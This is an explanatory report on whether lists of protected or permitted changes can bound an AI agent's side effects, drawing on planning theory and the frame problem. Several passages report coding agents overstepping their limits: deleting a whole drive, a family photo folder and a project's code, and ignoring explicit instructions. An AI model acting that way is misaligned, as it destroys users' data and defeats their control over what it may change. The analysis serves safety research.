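# Can explicit lists of what must not change bound an agent's side effects?

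## What a side effect is and what a list would have to do

In artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change that an agent causes while carrying out a plan but that is not part of its goal. The agent may be a robot, a planning program or a language model with access to someone's files. Its goal usually describes only a small part of the world, but the person who wrote the goal cares about much more. Researchers have proposed two broad remedies, and one is to list what the agent must not change. The other is to penalise change in general, with a formula called an impact measure, so that nobody has to name each thing worth keeping. The question is whether the list can replace the general penalty.

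### Goals, plans and what they leave out

Most of the vocabulary comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions before any of them is carried out. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. A *fluent* is a property of the world that can change over time, such as where a cup is or whether a file exists. In STRIPS, the simplest planning formalism in wide use, a state is the set of fluents that are true, and every other fluent counts as false.

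An *action* turns one state into another. It has preconditions (fluents that must be true before the agent can take it), an add list (fluents it makes true) and a delete list (fluents it makes false). Taking action *a* in state *s* gives the new state

(*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*)

which is the old state, minus what the action deletes, plus what it adds. Every other fluent keeps its value. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and a *goal* is a set of fluents that must be true at the end. Any final state that contains the goal fluents counts as success, whatever else it contains or lacks.

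In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Instead of the goal used in planning, it has a *reward function*, which assigns a number to what happens, and it tries to collect the highest total. This makes side effects somewhat worse. A planner has no preference between two plans that both reach its goal, so it might choose the destructive one by chance, whereas an agent that maximises reward will choose the destructive one whenever it scores even slightly better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the example that most later work repeats, in which a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase.

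*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect of a plan as any change to the state that results from carrying out the plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. This report uses that definition throughout. The definition is exact in STRIPS, where a fluent is a side effect if it is false at the start, true at the end and absent from the goal. The loss of a fluent is a side effect if the fluent is true at the start and false at the end.

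This definition is wider than the everyday meaning, because a side effect need not be harmful or accidental. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* (Klassen and McIlraith, 2021) points out that side effects are often causally necessary for the plan to work. The STRIPS version covers only changes that the planner's model can represent, but an inaccurate model can fail to predict a change that happens anyway, such as the loss of a user's file. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) therefore restates the definition in terms of change in the real world.

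### The disk-cleaning agent

The running example is an imagined case from *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994). A user tells a "softbot", a software robot, to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds, but the user then finds that it did so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of scientific papers) without first copying them to tape.

Suppose the disk holds a folder of papers and a browser cache, and deleting either would free enough space. The goal contains one fluent, that disk use is below 90 per cent. Each deletion reaches the goal with one side effect, the loss of whatever was deleted. Counting side effects therefore doesn't distinguish the two plans, and a planner that checks only the goal would accept either. Any user would see that only the cache rebuilds itself, but the model doesn't include that difference unless somebody adds a fluent for it.

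The user also can't just tell the agent to change nothing else, because freeing the space means deleting, compressing or moving something, or finding a bigger disk. Klassen and McIlraith call a side effect necessary if it occurs in every plan that reaches the goal, and discretionary otherwise. On this disk, the agent could delete either the papers or the cache, so neither loss is necessary, but every plan has some side effect. A useful instruction therefore has to separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

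Weld and Etzioni's case was hypothetical, but similar ones now happen to real users. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records a user's report that Google's coding tool Antigravity ran a delete command on the whole D: drive while trying to clear a project's cache, and that attempts to recover the data largely failed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared while Anthropic's Claude Cowork was tidying a desktop. The user could not see which files the agent was removing.

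Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting accounted for 44 per cent of those and deletion for 39 per cent. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover the data, 40 per cent of cases involved some permanent loss. The reports show that the 1994 scenario is now an ordinary kind of software failure, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents delete things they shouldn't, because people post about disasters more readily than about uneventful sessions.

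### Protection lists, permission lists and non-goals

A user who wants to prevent this will naturally write something down. People tend to call it a list of what the agent should not do, but it could be any of three quite different things.

A *protection list* names what must not change, and anything it leaves out may change. The dont-disturb constraint that Weld and Etzioni propose for their softbot works this way. A *permission list* names the only things that may change. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a test of coding agents, treats a task as a permission list when it counts an action as overeager if the action falls outside what the user authorised and either changes something or reads sensitive files.

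In a model with a hundred fluents, protecting sixty of them is the same as permitting changes to only the other forty. But protection lists and permission lists differ in how they treat things the author never thought about. If the disk also holds a folder of family photos that nobody mentioned, a protection list that names only the papers allows the agent to delete them, while a permission list that names only the cache does not. However, a permission list may prevent the agent from finishing its task if the author also forgot something harmless that the agent needs to change, such as a log file.

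Both lists name changes rather than commands. Software that supervises coding agents often blocks particular commands instead, which is weaker protection. As Zhong and colleagues observe, an agent that cannot run the standard delete command can still delete a file through a Python function or many other programs.

A *non-goal* is an outcome that a task description says the agent is not being asked to bring about. The term is common in software engineering. Industrial Empathy's *Design Docs at Google*, which describes the planning documents that Google's engineers write before they start coding, defines non-goals as things that could reasonably have been goals but that the team chose not to pursue. Negated goals such as "the system shouldn't crash" don't count. In its example, full transaction guarantees are a non-goal for a database, but the team may still pick a design that provides them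 if they give up nothing they care about.

So a non-goal forbids nothing. Suppose the user with the full disk adds, "Thinning out my old papers is not a goal here." The goal is still one fluent, disk use below 90 per cent, and every plan that achieved it before still does. The agent has no reason to delete the papers just to have fewer of them, but it may well delete them as a *means*, because they take up the most space. It may also delete them as a *by-product*, because they sit inside a folder of temporary files that it removes whole.

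| What the user writes | May the agent delete the papers? | May it delete the photos nobody mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection list: "The papers must stay." | No | Yes |
| Permission list: "Only the cache may go." | No | No |
| Non-goal: "Thinning out the papers is not a goal." | Yes | Yes |

A human assistant who heard the sentence about old papers would probably take it as a hint to leave them alone, and a language model might too. But the protection would then come from the listener's guess about what the user meant, since the text itself supplies none. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise say that one reason people write goals that permit harmful side effects is that they expect the system to fill in an incomplete goal with common sense.

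### Why people looked for an alternative to lists

An impact measure is a general penalty on how much an agent changes the world, or on how much it changes what can still be achieved there. Amodei and colleagues introduced the idea under the name "impact regularizer". A designer can always penalise breaking the vase, they wrote, but there may be many other disruptions, like shorting out a socket or damaging a wall, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise them all. They also argued that a penalty that worked for one task might carry over to the next, since knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning. In a footnote, they compared the difficulty of listing every disruption to the frame problem, the older puzzle of how to represent what actions leave unchanged without writing out every such fact.

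### The conditions on a list

The case against lists therefore rests mostly on the claim that they cannot be complete. But a list needs more than completeness to *bound* side effects. The agent must stay within what the list allows, and everything the list allows must be acceptable to the user. Six conditions must hold for this, and the following sections test them on worked examples.

The list's vocabulary must be able to express what matters. A file system records names, sizes and dates, but has no field for "irreplaceable", so Weld and Etzioni use a stand-in, whether the file is on tape. Sometimes there is no stand-in. Klassen and McIlraith warn that if a goal doesn't mention the vase, the planning language may have no way to represent a broken vase. Users can also make mistakes with a rich vocabulary. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise describe users who don't know which fluents a model contains,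 or who misjudge what one refers to, such as how small an object has to be to count as "small".

Even when something can be expressed in a list, the list still has to *cover* it. A protection list must name it, and a permission list must not accidentally allow changes to it through an entry such as "everything on the desktop". The usual obstacle is that the author didn't foresee the damage. For example, someone who tells a robot to cross a room is thinking about the far side of the room and may not consider what the robot could damage on the way.

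The agent also has to predict which of its actions would change a listed thing. Weld and Etzioni assume that it can. Their agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, its actions have fully predictable effects, and each action's description includes every change the action makes. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, say that some incompleteness in the model is inevitable in complex real-world settings. An instruction to protect the source files does little if the agent believes it is only running a code checker. In a small experiment, Zhong and colleagues set up 11 projects in which a routine command, such as a code checker or a build script, also destroyed or overwrote files. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, did the damage in ten of them. In the other, it decompiled the program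 first and asked the user.

Each entry on a list is also a rule, and somebody has to foresee its exceptions. It is sensible to say that files backed up on tape may be deleted, unless the tape is unreadable, or that the cache may be deleted, unless it holds the only copy of an unsaved draft. Planning researchers call the general difficulty the qualification problem, which is how to state a rule about actions when nobody can list all the conditions that could defeat it.

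"Unchanged" also needs a baseline, a state or course of events to measure change against. Weld and Etzioni use the state of the world when the user gives the command, which works as long as only the agent changes anything. If a co-author edits one of the papers while the agent is cleaning, an agent told to keep the paper as it was might undo the edit. Amodei and colleagues consider comparing with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, but note that doing nothing is not always harmless or even well defined, for instance when a robot is already carrying a heavy box. It also matters when the comparison is made. Klassen and McIlraith describe a plan for buying groceries that leaves the front door open for the whole trip and locks it on return. Comparing only the first and last states would not reveal that the door had been left open.

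Finally, the agent has to keep to the list. A classical planner always does, because it discards any plan that breaks a constraint. A language-model agent receives the list as text among its other instructions. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it acknowledged the instruction and then ignored it. In other cases the instruction had dropped out of the model's working context when the software condensed a long session. One user gave an agent a short, clear permission list, asking it to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all of the project's code.

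## Why stating what stays the same takes so many statements

Amodei and colleagues compared the task of listing every disruption with the frame problem, which logicians have worked on since 1969 and have largely solved. The solutions replace tens of thousands of statements about what doesn't change with a few hundred. If avoiding side effects were the same problem, a short and complete list should be possible. Whether it is the same problem depends on how those solutions work and what they assume.

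### Painting, moving and frame axioms

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted programs that would decide what to do by logical deduction, starting from sentences about the world and the effects of actions. Such a program needs sentences about what each action changes, and far more sentences about what each action leaves unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules. After someone paints an object a certain colour, the object has that colour. After someone moves an object to a certain place, the object is at that place. Suppose object A is red and in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would expect A to be blue and in the garden, but the two rules imply only that it is in the garden. A deduction must hold in every case consistent with its premises,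 and neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

Two more sentences supply the missing information: an object keeps its colour when someone moves it, and it keeps its position when someone paints it. These are *frame axioms*, statements that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. McCarthy's version, in the 1987 draft *The Frame Problem Today*, also covers the objects that nobody touched. Moving a block changes no block's colour and no other block's location, and painting a block changes no block's location and no other block's colour. So two kinds of action and two kinds of fluent already require four frame axioms, twice the number of rules about effects.

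Most actions don't change most fluents, so a world with *M* actions and *N* fluents needs almost *M* × *N* frame axioms. With 100 actions and 200 fluents, there are 20,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes three fluents, 300 of those pairs are effects and the other 19,700 each need a frame axiom. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) gives a worst case of twice the product, or 40,000 here, because a true-or-false fluent may need one axiom for staying true and another for staying false.

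The person writing the axioms must also think of all of them, and the program must reason with all of them. Each new action can add as many as 200 pairs to consider, even if it changes only one thing.

### Stating the default once

Since nearly all of these axioms have the same content, the natural remedy is to state it once, as a default rule that a fluent keeps its value unless something is known to change it. Researchers call this rule the *law of inertia*, and versions of the remedy differ mainly in what counts as "known to change it".

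STRIPS has the simplest answer, which McCarthy's notes *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980) sum up as "nothing changes except what is said to change". The program applies an action's add and delete lists and copies everything else into the next state. Moving A to the garden deletes "A is in the house" and adds "A is in the garden". A's colour stays the same because the action's description doesn't mention it. The world above needs 100 action descriptions and no frame axioms.

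McCarthy called this solution "rather naive", because it works only if people restrict what they try to express. Suppose a program describes stacks of blocks with the fluent "x is on y", and someone adds the fluent "x is above y". Moving a block now changes which blocks are above which, but the action's description lists only changes to what is on what, so the program is left with some false information. The designer can fix this by treating "on" as primary and computing "above" from it, but McCarthy argued that everyday life has no clear division between primary and secondary facts. If Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, whether his wife, car and clothes went too depends on whether he was moving house or taking a trip.

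McCarthy proposed *circumscription*, which the same notes sum up as the assumption that nothing changes except what can be shown to change. Unlike in STRIPS, the changes don't have to appear in the action's description. The program can deduce them from anything else it knows, including facts that someone adds later.

Ordinary logic can't express such an assumption, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, and the law of inertia has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. The encyclopedia's example is moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its colour. A program should be able to conclude that moved objects keep their colour, then withdraw that conclusion when it learns about the paint. Logics that allow this are called non-monotonic. McCarthy's *Circumscription* presents the idea as a way of jumping to the conclusion that the objects one can show to have a property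 are the only objects that have it.

McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied this to the frame problem by circumscribing abnormality. Write do(*a*, *s*) for the situation that results from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and Ab(*f*, *a*, *s*) for the claim that fluent *f* is abnormal, meaning that it is an exception to inertia when *a* happens in *s*. One axiom then stands in for all the frame axioms:

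holds(*f*, *s*) ∧ ¬Ab(*f*, *a*, *s*) → holds(*f*, do(*a*, *s*))

If a fluent holds before an action and is not an exception, it holds afterwards. The program then assumes that there are no more exceptions than its other axioms require. It considers only the *minimal* models, the versions of events in which removing any of the exceptions would contradict an axiom, and concludes whatever is true in all of them.

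### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a short story that became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. They set it out at greater length in an article the following year. In the story, Fred is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots him.

The test uses four axioms. The first three are that Fred is alive at the start, that loading the gun makes it loaded, and that shooting the loaded gun kills Fred, which is an exception to the inertia of his being alive. The fourth is the general axiom above. No axiom covers waiting, so nothing should change while the shooter waits, and Fred should die. But two versions of events are minimal.

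| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one exception to inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected story | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred dead | Fred stops being alive at the shot |
| Unwanted story | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded | Fred alive | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

The axioms require at least one exception, because either the gun is still loaded when it is fired, which forces an exception, or it has become unloaded beforehand, which is itself an exception. Each story therefore has one exception, the fewest possible. Neither set of exceptions contains the other, so minimising change gives no reason to prefer the first story. The program can conclude only that Fred is either alive or dead after the shot.

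People reject the second story at once because waiting doesn't unload guns. That judgement is about causes, but the procedure compares only sets of changes. The second story replaces Fred's death with another change, the unexplained unloading of the gun. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in two other non-monotonic logics, so the details of circumscription weren't the cause.

They observed that the exception comes as late as possible in the expected story, so a preference for late exceptions would give the right answer here. But it isn't a general principle. They noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to suppose the gun was no longer loaded. They also complained that such repairs reverse the proper order of justification, because a researcher first decides which conclusions are sensible and then looks for a minimisation rule that produces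 them.

Later researchers found repairs that work. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, review several, including one by Baker from 1989. It adds axioms about which situations exist, so that in some situation Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, whether or not the story ever reaches it. Shooting in that situation is an exception in every version of events. Unloading the gun during the wait therefore adds an exception without avoiding another, so the unwanted story is no longer minimal. Vo and Foo conclude that circumscription gives the right answers only when someone designs the minimisation for the particular domain.

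In 1980 the logician Raymond Reiter proposed another remedy for the frame problem, a default rule. If a fact held before an action, and assuming that it still holds leads to no contradiction, one may conclude that it does. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the Yale example cast doubt on this rule too, although Hanks and McDermott had tested a different rule, about abnormality. In 1987 other researchers noticed that rules of Reiter's kind closely matched rules in the programming language Prolog, and his default later became the basis of working software.

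### Successor-state axioms

Another group of researchers stopped trying to minimise change and instead wrote down what causes it. In a small example from Lifschitz, Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob enters. The only rule about effects is that whoever enters is then in the room. Two further axioms determine where everyone is afterwards. One is that anyone who was outside before and is inside afterwards must have entered. The other is that nobody who was inside before is outside afterwards, because the example has no action for leaving. So Alice is still in the room and Carol is still outside.

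Such statements are *explanation closure axioms*. Each one lists every way a fluent can change, so if none of those things happened, the fluent kept its value. Frame axioms were so numerous because they had to mention the actions that are irrelevant to each fluent, and explanation closure axioms can leave those out. Software specifications use the same device.

In 1991 Reiter combined the explanation closure axioms with the rules about effects, giving one *successor-state axiom* for each fluent. For a fluent *F* that is true or false of an object *x*, it has the form

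*F*(*x*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*x*, *a*, *s*) ∨ (*F*(*x*, *s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*x*, *a*, *s*))

Here γ⁺ describes all the conditions under which action *a* makes *F* true, and γ⁻ describes all the conditions under which it makes *F* false. So *F* is true after an action if and only if either the action made it true, or it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, work this out for the fluent "broken". Their imagined world has three relevant causes. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, exploding a bomb next to an object breaks it, and repairing an object makes it unbroken. For any action that is possible in the situation, the axiom is then that *x* is broken afterwards if and only if

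- the action was dropping *x*, and *x* was fragile; or
- the action was exploding a bomb, and *x* was next to the bomb; or
- *x* was already broken, and the action was not repairing *x*.

When a robot paints a wall, it neither drops the vase nor explodes a bomb. If the vase wasn't already broken, all three conditions for the vase being broken fail, so it is still unbroken afterwards. The same axiom covers opening doors, moving boxes and every other action in the model, so nobody has to write a separate statement that painting walls doesn't break vases.

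The method also solves the Yale shooting problem. In that example, only loading affects whether the gun is loaded, so the successor-state axiom is that the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it or it was loaded before. Waiting therefore leaves it loaded, and the shot kills Fred. The unwanted story, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, contradicts this axiom.

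For 100 actions and 200 fluents, Soutchanski's count comes to 300 axioms: 200 successor-state axioms, one for each fluent, and 100 precondition axioms, one for each action, which state when the action is possible. These replace up to 40,000 frame axioms. The total leaves out the statements that actions with different names are different actions. There are 4,950 pairs of actions, but a program can generate those statements. Each successor-state axiom stays fairly short because few actions affect any one fluent.

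### What "solved" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", while Soutchanski says Reiter's method solves it "sometimes". The basic version of the method covers only actions that happen one at a time, take no time and have a single possible outcome. It also requires someone to write every indirect effect into the axioms beforehand. Researchers have since extended the method in several ways. For example, Bacchus and colleagues treat an action with an uncertain outcome as one of several actions that each have a single outcome, and the agent doesn't know which one it has performed.

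Other assumptions concern what the person writing the axioms knows. In teaching slides on the same formalism, Brachman and Levesque (2005) list among its limits that it allows no hidden events from outside and no unnamed events. Vo and Foo point out that many solutions assume that actions always succeed, and that a fluent changes only when the reasoner knows of an action that could have changed it. Reiter's method depends on a strong form of that second assumption, *causal completeness*, which requires the conditions for a fluent to become true or false to include every cause of that change.

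Under causal completeness, omitting a cause can lead a program to a false conclusion instead of leaving the question open. Suppose nobody wrote down that a robot can break a vase by bumping into it. With explicit frame axioms, and none about bumping and vases, the program could not determine whether the vase survives a bump. With the successor-state axiom above, it can prove that the vase survives, since bumping is not among the listed causes. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is false because the list is incomplete. Zhong and colleagues' build scripts, which also destroyed files, would cause the same error in any model that described them only as building software.

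Under these assumptions, though, reasoning about non-change can take very little computation. In his draft, McCarthy considers a robot that has taken 1,000 actions and needs to know whether a block is still the same colour. Checking each action separately might take 1,000 steps. But if all the actions moved blocks, and moving blocks affects only their locations, the robot can conclude in one step that no colour changed, however long the sequence was. McCarthy conceded that this works only when actions fall into natural classes. If it were completely random which actions affected which fluents, and each effect depended on the values of all the others, a program might have to trace every fluent through the whole sequence, and people couldn't easily tell what had changed either.

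The assumptions also explain a remark in *The Frame Problem Today* (McCarthy, 1987), a draft abstract for a conference talk. McCarthy wrote that the frame problem "is readily solved" when a program has fixed sets of actions and fluents built into it. It is "most acute" when the system must be open-ended, able to accept descriptions of new kinds of events and fluents. People can learn about a new kind of fact and fit it in with what they already know. McCarthy observed that most AI practitioners in 1987 didn't build systems that could do this, so they could avoid the problem.

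The 100-by-200 world shows what openness costs. Suppose someone adds a new action that changes three fluents. With successor-state axioms, the author edits three axioms and writes one precondition, which is a small job. To know that those are the right three, however, the author has to have considered all 200 fluents, or to understand the action well enough to dismiss most of them at once. A new fluent likewise takes only one new axiom, but its author must know which of the 100 actions affect it. Reiter's method reduces the writing without supplying the knowledge. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that even the claim that most things stay the same depends on which properties one counts.)

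A coding agent is open-ended in McCarthy's sense. It can write and run a new program, which amounts to a new action. The software it installs brings new files, settings and running processes that can also change. Nobody has written successor-state axioms that cover all these actions, files, settings and processes.

### Describing non-change and demanding it

The two papers that compare side effects with the frame problem make claims of different strength. Amodei and colleagues write only, in a footnote, "Intuitively, this seems related". Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write that avoiding side effects "poses a version of the 'frame problem'", because each action can have many effects and explicitly penalising all the bad ones is impractical. They would like designers to specify only what an agent should do, not what it shouldn't.

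A frame axiom describes what an action leaves unchanged, and it is true or false regardless of what anyone wants. A constraint requires the agent to choose actions that leave something unchanged, and the agent can obey or break it. Suppose the robot can push the box straight through the vase or carry it around, and its model correctly predicts that only the first route breaks the vase. The frame problem is solved for this robot, but it may still break the vase, because its goal is only to get the box across the room and both routes do that. Adding one constraint, that the vase must be unbroken at the end, rules out the first route.

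Suppose the robot still has the constraint but knows nothing about what its actions leave unchanged. If it accepts only plans that it can prove safe, it must reject the detour as well, because it can't prove that carrying a box around a vase leaves the vase unbroken. If it rejects only plans that it can prove harmful, it will accept any action whose harmful effects nobody described. So the robot does need a solution to the frame problem in order to check plans against a list. Reiter's axioms help an agent predict which actions would change a listed thing, which is one condition for a useful list, but they don't determine what should be on the list.

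A protection list also avoids the original problem's multiplication of actions by fluents. The constraint that the vase stay unbroken covers dropping it, bumping it, bombing it and methods nobody has thought of, provided the agent can predict the result. In a world with 200 fluents, the list needs at most 200 entries, and adding 1,000 actions wouldn't lengthen it. The multiplication returns only if someone writes a separate prohibition for each harmful action and each thing it could harm.

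Turner and colleagues can reply that there are too many things worth protecting to list. In their example, a factory agent's full objective is to assemble widgets without spilling the paint, breaking the conveyor belt, injuring workers, "etc.", and nobody knows how to write out the "etc." That is a fair point about factories, but it doesn't apply to SafeLife, the environment they used for their tests. SafeLife is a grid game in which coloured cells live and die by simple rules, and they measured side effects by how much the green cells differed from how they would have developed without the agent. A protection list for that measure needs only one entry, the green cells. The designers deliberately withheld that entry from the agent to see whether a general penalty could work without it, so the experiment is not evidence that the list would have been hard to write. SafeLife has fixed rules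 and fixed kinds of cell, which makes it the sort of world in which McCarthy thought the frame problem was easy.

Using one default to cover everything unlisted does carry over. STRIPS assumes that nothing changes except what is said to change, and a permission list requires that nothing change except what the user allows. If the user is content for five of the 200 fluents to change, the permission list needs five entries, while a protection list would need 195.

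The two defaults need different support, however. The law of inertia rests on the observation that most actions leave most things alone, while the default in a permission list rests on a guess about what people want. Amodei and colleagues offer a reason to think the guess is often right. The present state of things may already reflect human preferences, so disturbing it will be bad on average. There are still plenty of exceptions, and the user has to decide what they are. Exceptions to inertia, in contrast, can be discovered by observing what an action does, such as what paint does to a block. Turner and colleagues, for example, want a housekeeping agent to clean a dining room "without radically rearranging furniture". Some chairs will have to move, and the user has to decide how far they may move, since this can't be determined from facts about chairs.

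Turning inertia from a prediction into a demand can lead an agent to undo a co-author's edit. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent penalised for any distance from the starting state would resist changes caused by nature or other agents. A law of inertia doesn't have this effect, because it is used only to predict what will happen, and the edit is one more known cause of change.

Amodei and colleagues' weaker claim therefore holds up better than Turner and colleagues' stronger one. Avoiding side effects is related to the frame problem because a list of protected fluents can use the defaults developed for the frame problem and needs the predictions they support. Both problems also become hard when new kinds of actions and things keep appearing. But the frame problem can be called solved because 40,000 axioms were reduced to 300, and a list of protected fluents never had the difficulty that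 this reduction removed. If the fluents are fixed and someone knows which of them matter, the list is short enough to write down, and a planner can check every plan against it.

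## Planning constraints that name what must not be disturbed

Weld and Etzioni worked out such a check in 1994, using two kinds of constraint that a user can write down: *dont-disturb*, for things the agent must never do, and *restore*, for things it should put back when it finishes. They didn't try to represent harm in general, although their paper's title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

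Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores every state of the world. An agent with a utility function looks for the best plan, and in the worst case it has to examine every plan to find it. An agent with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking any of them. Constraints can express less than a utility function, but they fit easily into existing planning programs, so Weld and Etzioni preferred them.

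### Forbidding new violations

A dont-disturb constraint contains a logical sentence *C*, which may include variables. For the full disk, Weld and Etzioni write

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and *f* can be anything. The constraint therefore applies to the condition that *f* is on tape or still a file on the disk, for each *f*.

Let *W*₀ describe the world at the start and *W*ⱼ describe it after the *j*th action of a plan with *n* actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every way θ of filling in the variables,

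if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ

where ⊨ means "implies". So every instance of *C* that was true at the start must also be true after each action. The constraint places no restriction on instances that were false at the start. In Weld and Etzioni's example, *C* is that a user called Gore has read-protected all his files. The agent must not make any protected file readable, but if one of the files is readable already, the agent doesn't have to protect it.

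This also lets the agent clean up after itself. It can delete a scratch file it created without first copying it to tape, because the file was neither on tape nor on the disk at the start.

Forbidding only new violations keeps the list free of contradictions. If one user demands that every file be read-protected and another demands that the project's web page be readable, no agent can meet both demands. Weld and Etzioni point out that checking such demands for consistency is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can do it in every case. The two demands are compatible as dont-disturb constraints, because they only require the page to stay readable if it starts readable, or protected if it starts protected. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

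Weld and Etzioni allow dont-disturb(*P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*)), which they read as a ban on changing *P* for any object. Under their literal definition, this constraint forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start. Two separate constraints, dont-disturb(*P*(*x*)) and dont-disturb(¬*P*(*x*)), express the intended ban.

A consistent list can still make a task impossible. Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb constraints above the user's orders, so if the softbot can free up disk space only by deleting valuable LaTeX files, it should refuse.

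### Four responses to a threat

Their planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve its goal or make other actions possible. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. A function called *violation* returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For example, making *P* false breaks "*P* or *Q*" only if *Q* is false too, so violation(¬*P*, *P* ∨ *Q*) returns ¬*Q*. If the function returns "false", there is no conflict and the planner can add the action. Otherwise it must choose one of four responses.

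| Response | When the planner can use it | Example on the full disk |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start. | The agent deletes a scratch file that it created itself. |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can prevent. | Emptying a temporary folder would delete a paper stored there, so the agent moves the paper out first. |
| Evade | The planner can ensure that the violation condition is false once the action is done. | The agent copies a paper to tape and then deletes it. |
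| Refuse | Always. | The agent gives up the deletion and looks for another way to free space. |

Weld and Etzioni give the example of a command that deletes the file paper.tex. The function returns the condition that paper.tex is not on tape. The planner can't disavow the effect, because paper.tex existed at the start, and it can't confront it, because the command deletes the file unconditionally. It must either copy the file to tape or leave the command out of the plan.

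The tape rule also protects the folder of family photos that nobody mentioned, because *f* ranges over every file. So an entry on a protection list can cover a whole kind of thing, including members its author never thought about. The disadvantage is that the rule also covers the browser cache, so the agent has to copy the cache to tape before clearing it unless the author adds an exception. Erasing the tape copy of paper.tex once the file is gone from the disk would also break the rule, so the same check catches it.

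The check takes little computation. For an action with *e* effects and a constraint containing *c* basic conditions, one call to the function takes time proportional to *e* × *c*. Checking an action with three effects against 200 constraints of two conditions each would take about 1,200 comparisons. Refusing in response takes a fixed amount of time, while disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting state.

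Weld and Etzioni found it harder to estimate how the constraints affect the number of plans the planner must consider. Each refusal removes an option, which may shorten the search. But it may also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever if none exists.

### Putting things back

Some conditions matter only when the agent has finished. An agent searching through old mail may have to uncompress files to read them, and few users would mind as long as it compressed them again. A dont-disturb constraint would rule this out, because it applies after every action. The constraint restore(compressed(*f*)) applies only after the last one. With *G* as the goal, a plan satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every θ,

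if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ

The last part exempts anything the goal contradicts. If the user asks for a particular file to be uncompressed, the agent can leave it uncompressed.

Weld and Etzioni treat dont-disturb as a safety constraint that should override orders. They treat restore as a background preference for tidiness, which should yield to orders because it would be odd for an agent to refuse a command just to avoid leaving one file uncompressed.

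The planner handles tidiness in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring any mess. It then adds a clean-up goal for each restore constraint that the plan breaks, and tries to extend the plan to achieve these goals. If it can't achieve one, it drops that goal and tries the next.

This procedure can miss a tidy plan. If two actions would achieve the goal and only one makes a mess, the planner may pick the messy one in the first phase and never revisit that choice. Weld and Etzioni say this didn't happen in the cases they investigated. They say this is because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, and clean-up goals seldom interfere with each other.

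Deleting the only copy of a paper is irreversible. If the user had written restore(isa(*f*, file)), the planner would free the space, find no way to bring the papers back, drop the clean-up goals and carry out the plan. A restore constraint therefore gives no protection against permanent loss, which is what the disk's owner cares about most.

### What the 1994 planner takes for granted

All of this assumes complete knowledge, predictable actions and a world that only the agent changes. Weld and Etzioni also ban general rules for deriving one fact from another, so whoever defines an action must list every change it makes. For example, the definition of moving block A off block B must state that B's top becomes clear, even though that follows from the move. If the definition of a "delete folder" action omitted the deletion of the files inside, the violation function would find no conflict and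 the planner would add the action.

In *The XII Planner*, Weld, Golden and Etzioni describe a later program that can work with incomplete information and gather more as it goes. It still assumes that the information it has is correct. Under the tape rule, an agent that mistakenly believed paper.tex was on tape would delete the file and lose the paper, and its plan would pass every check.

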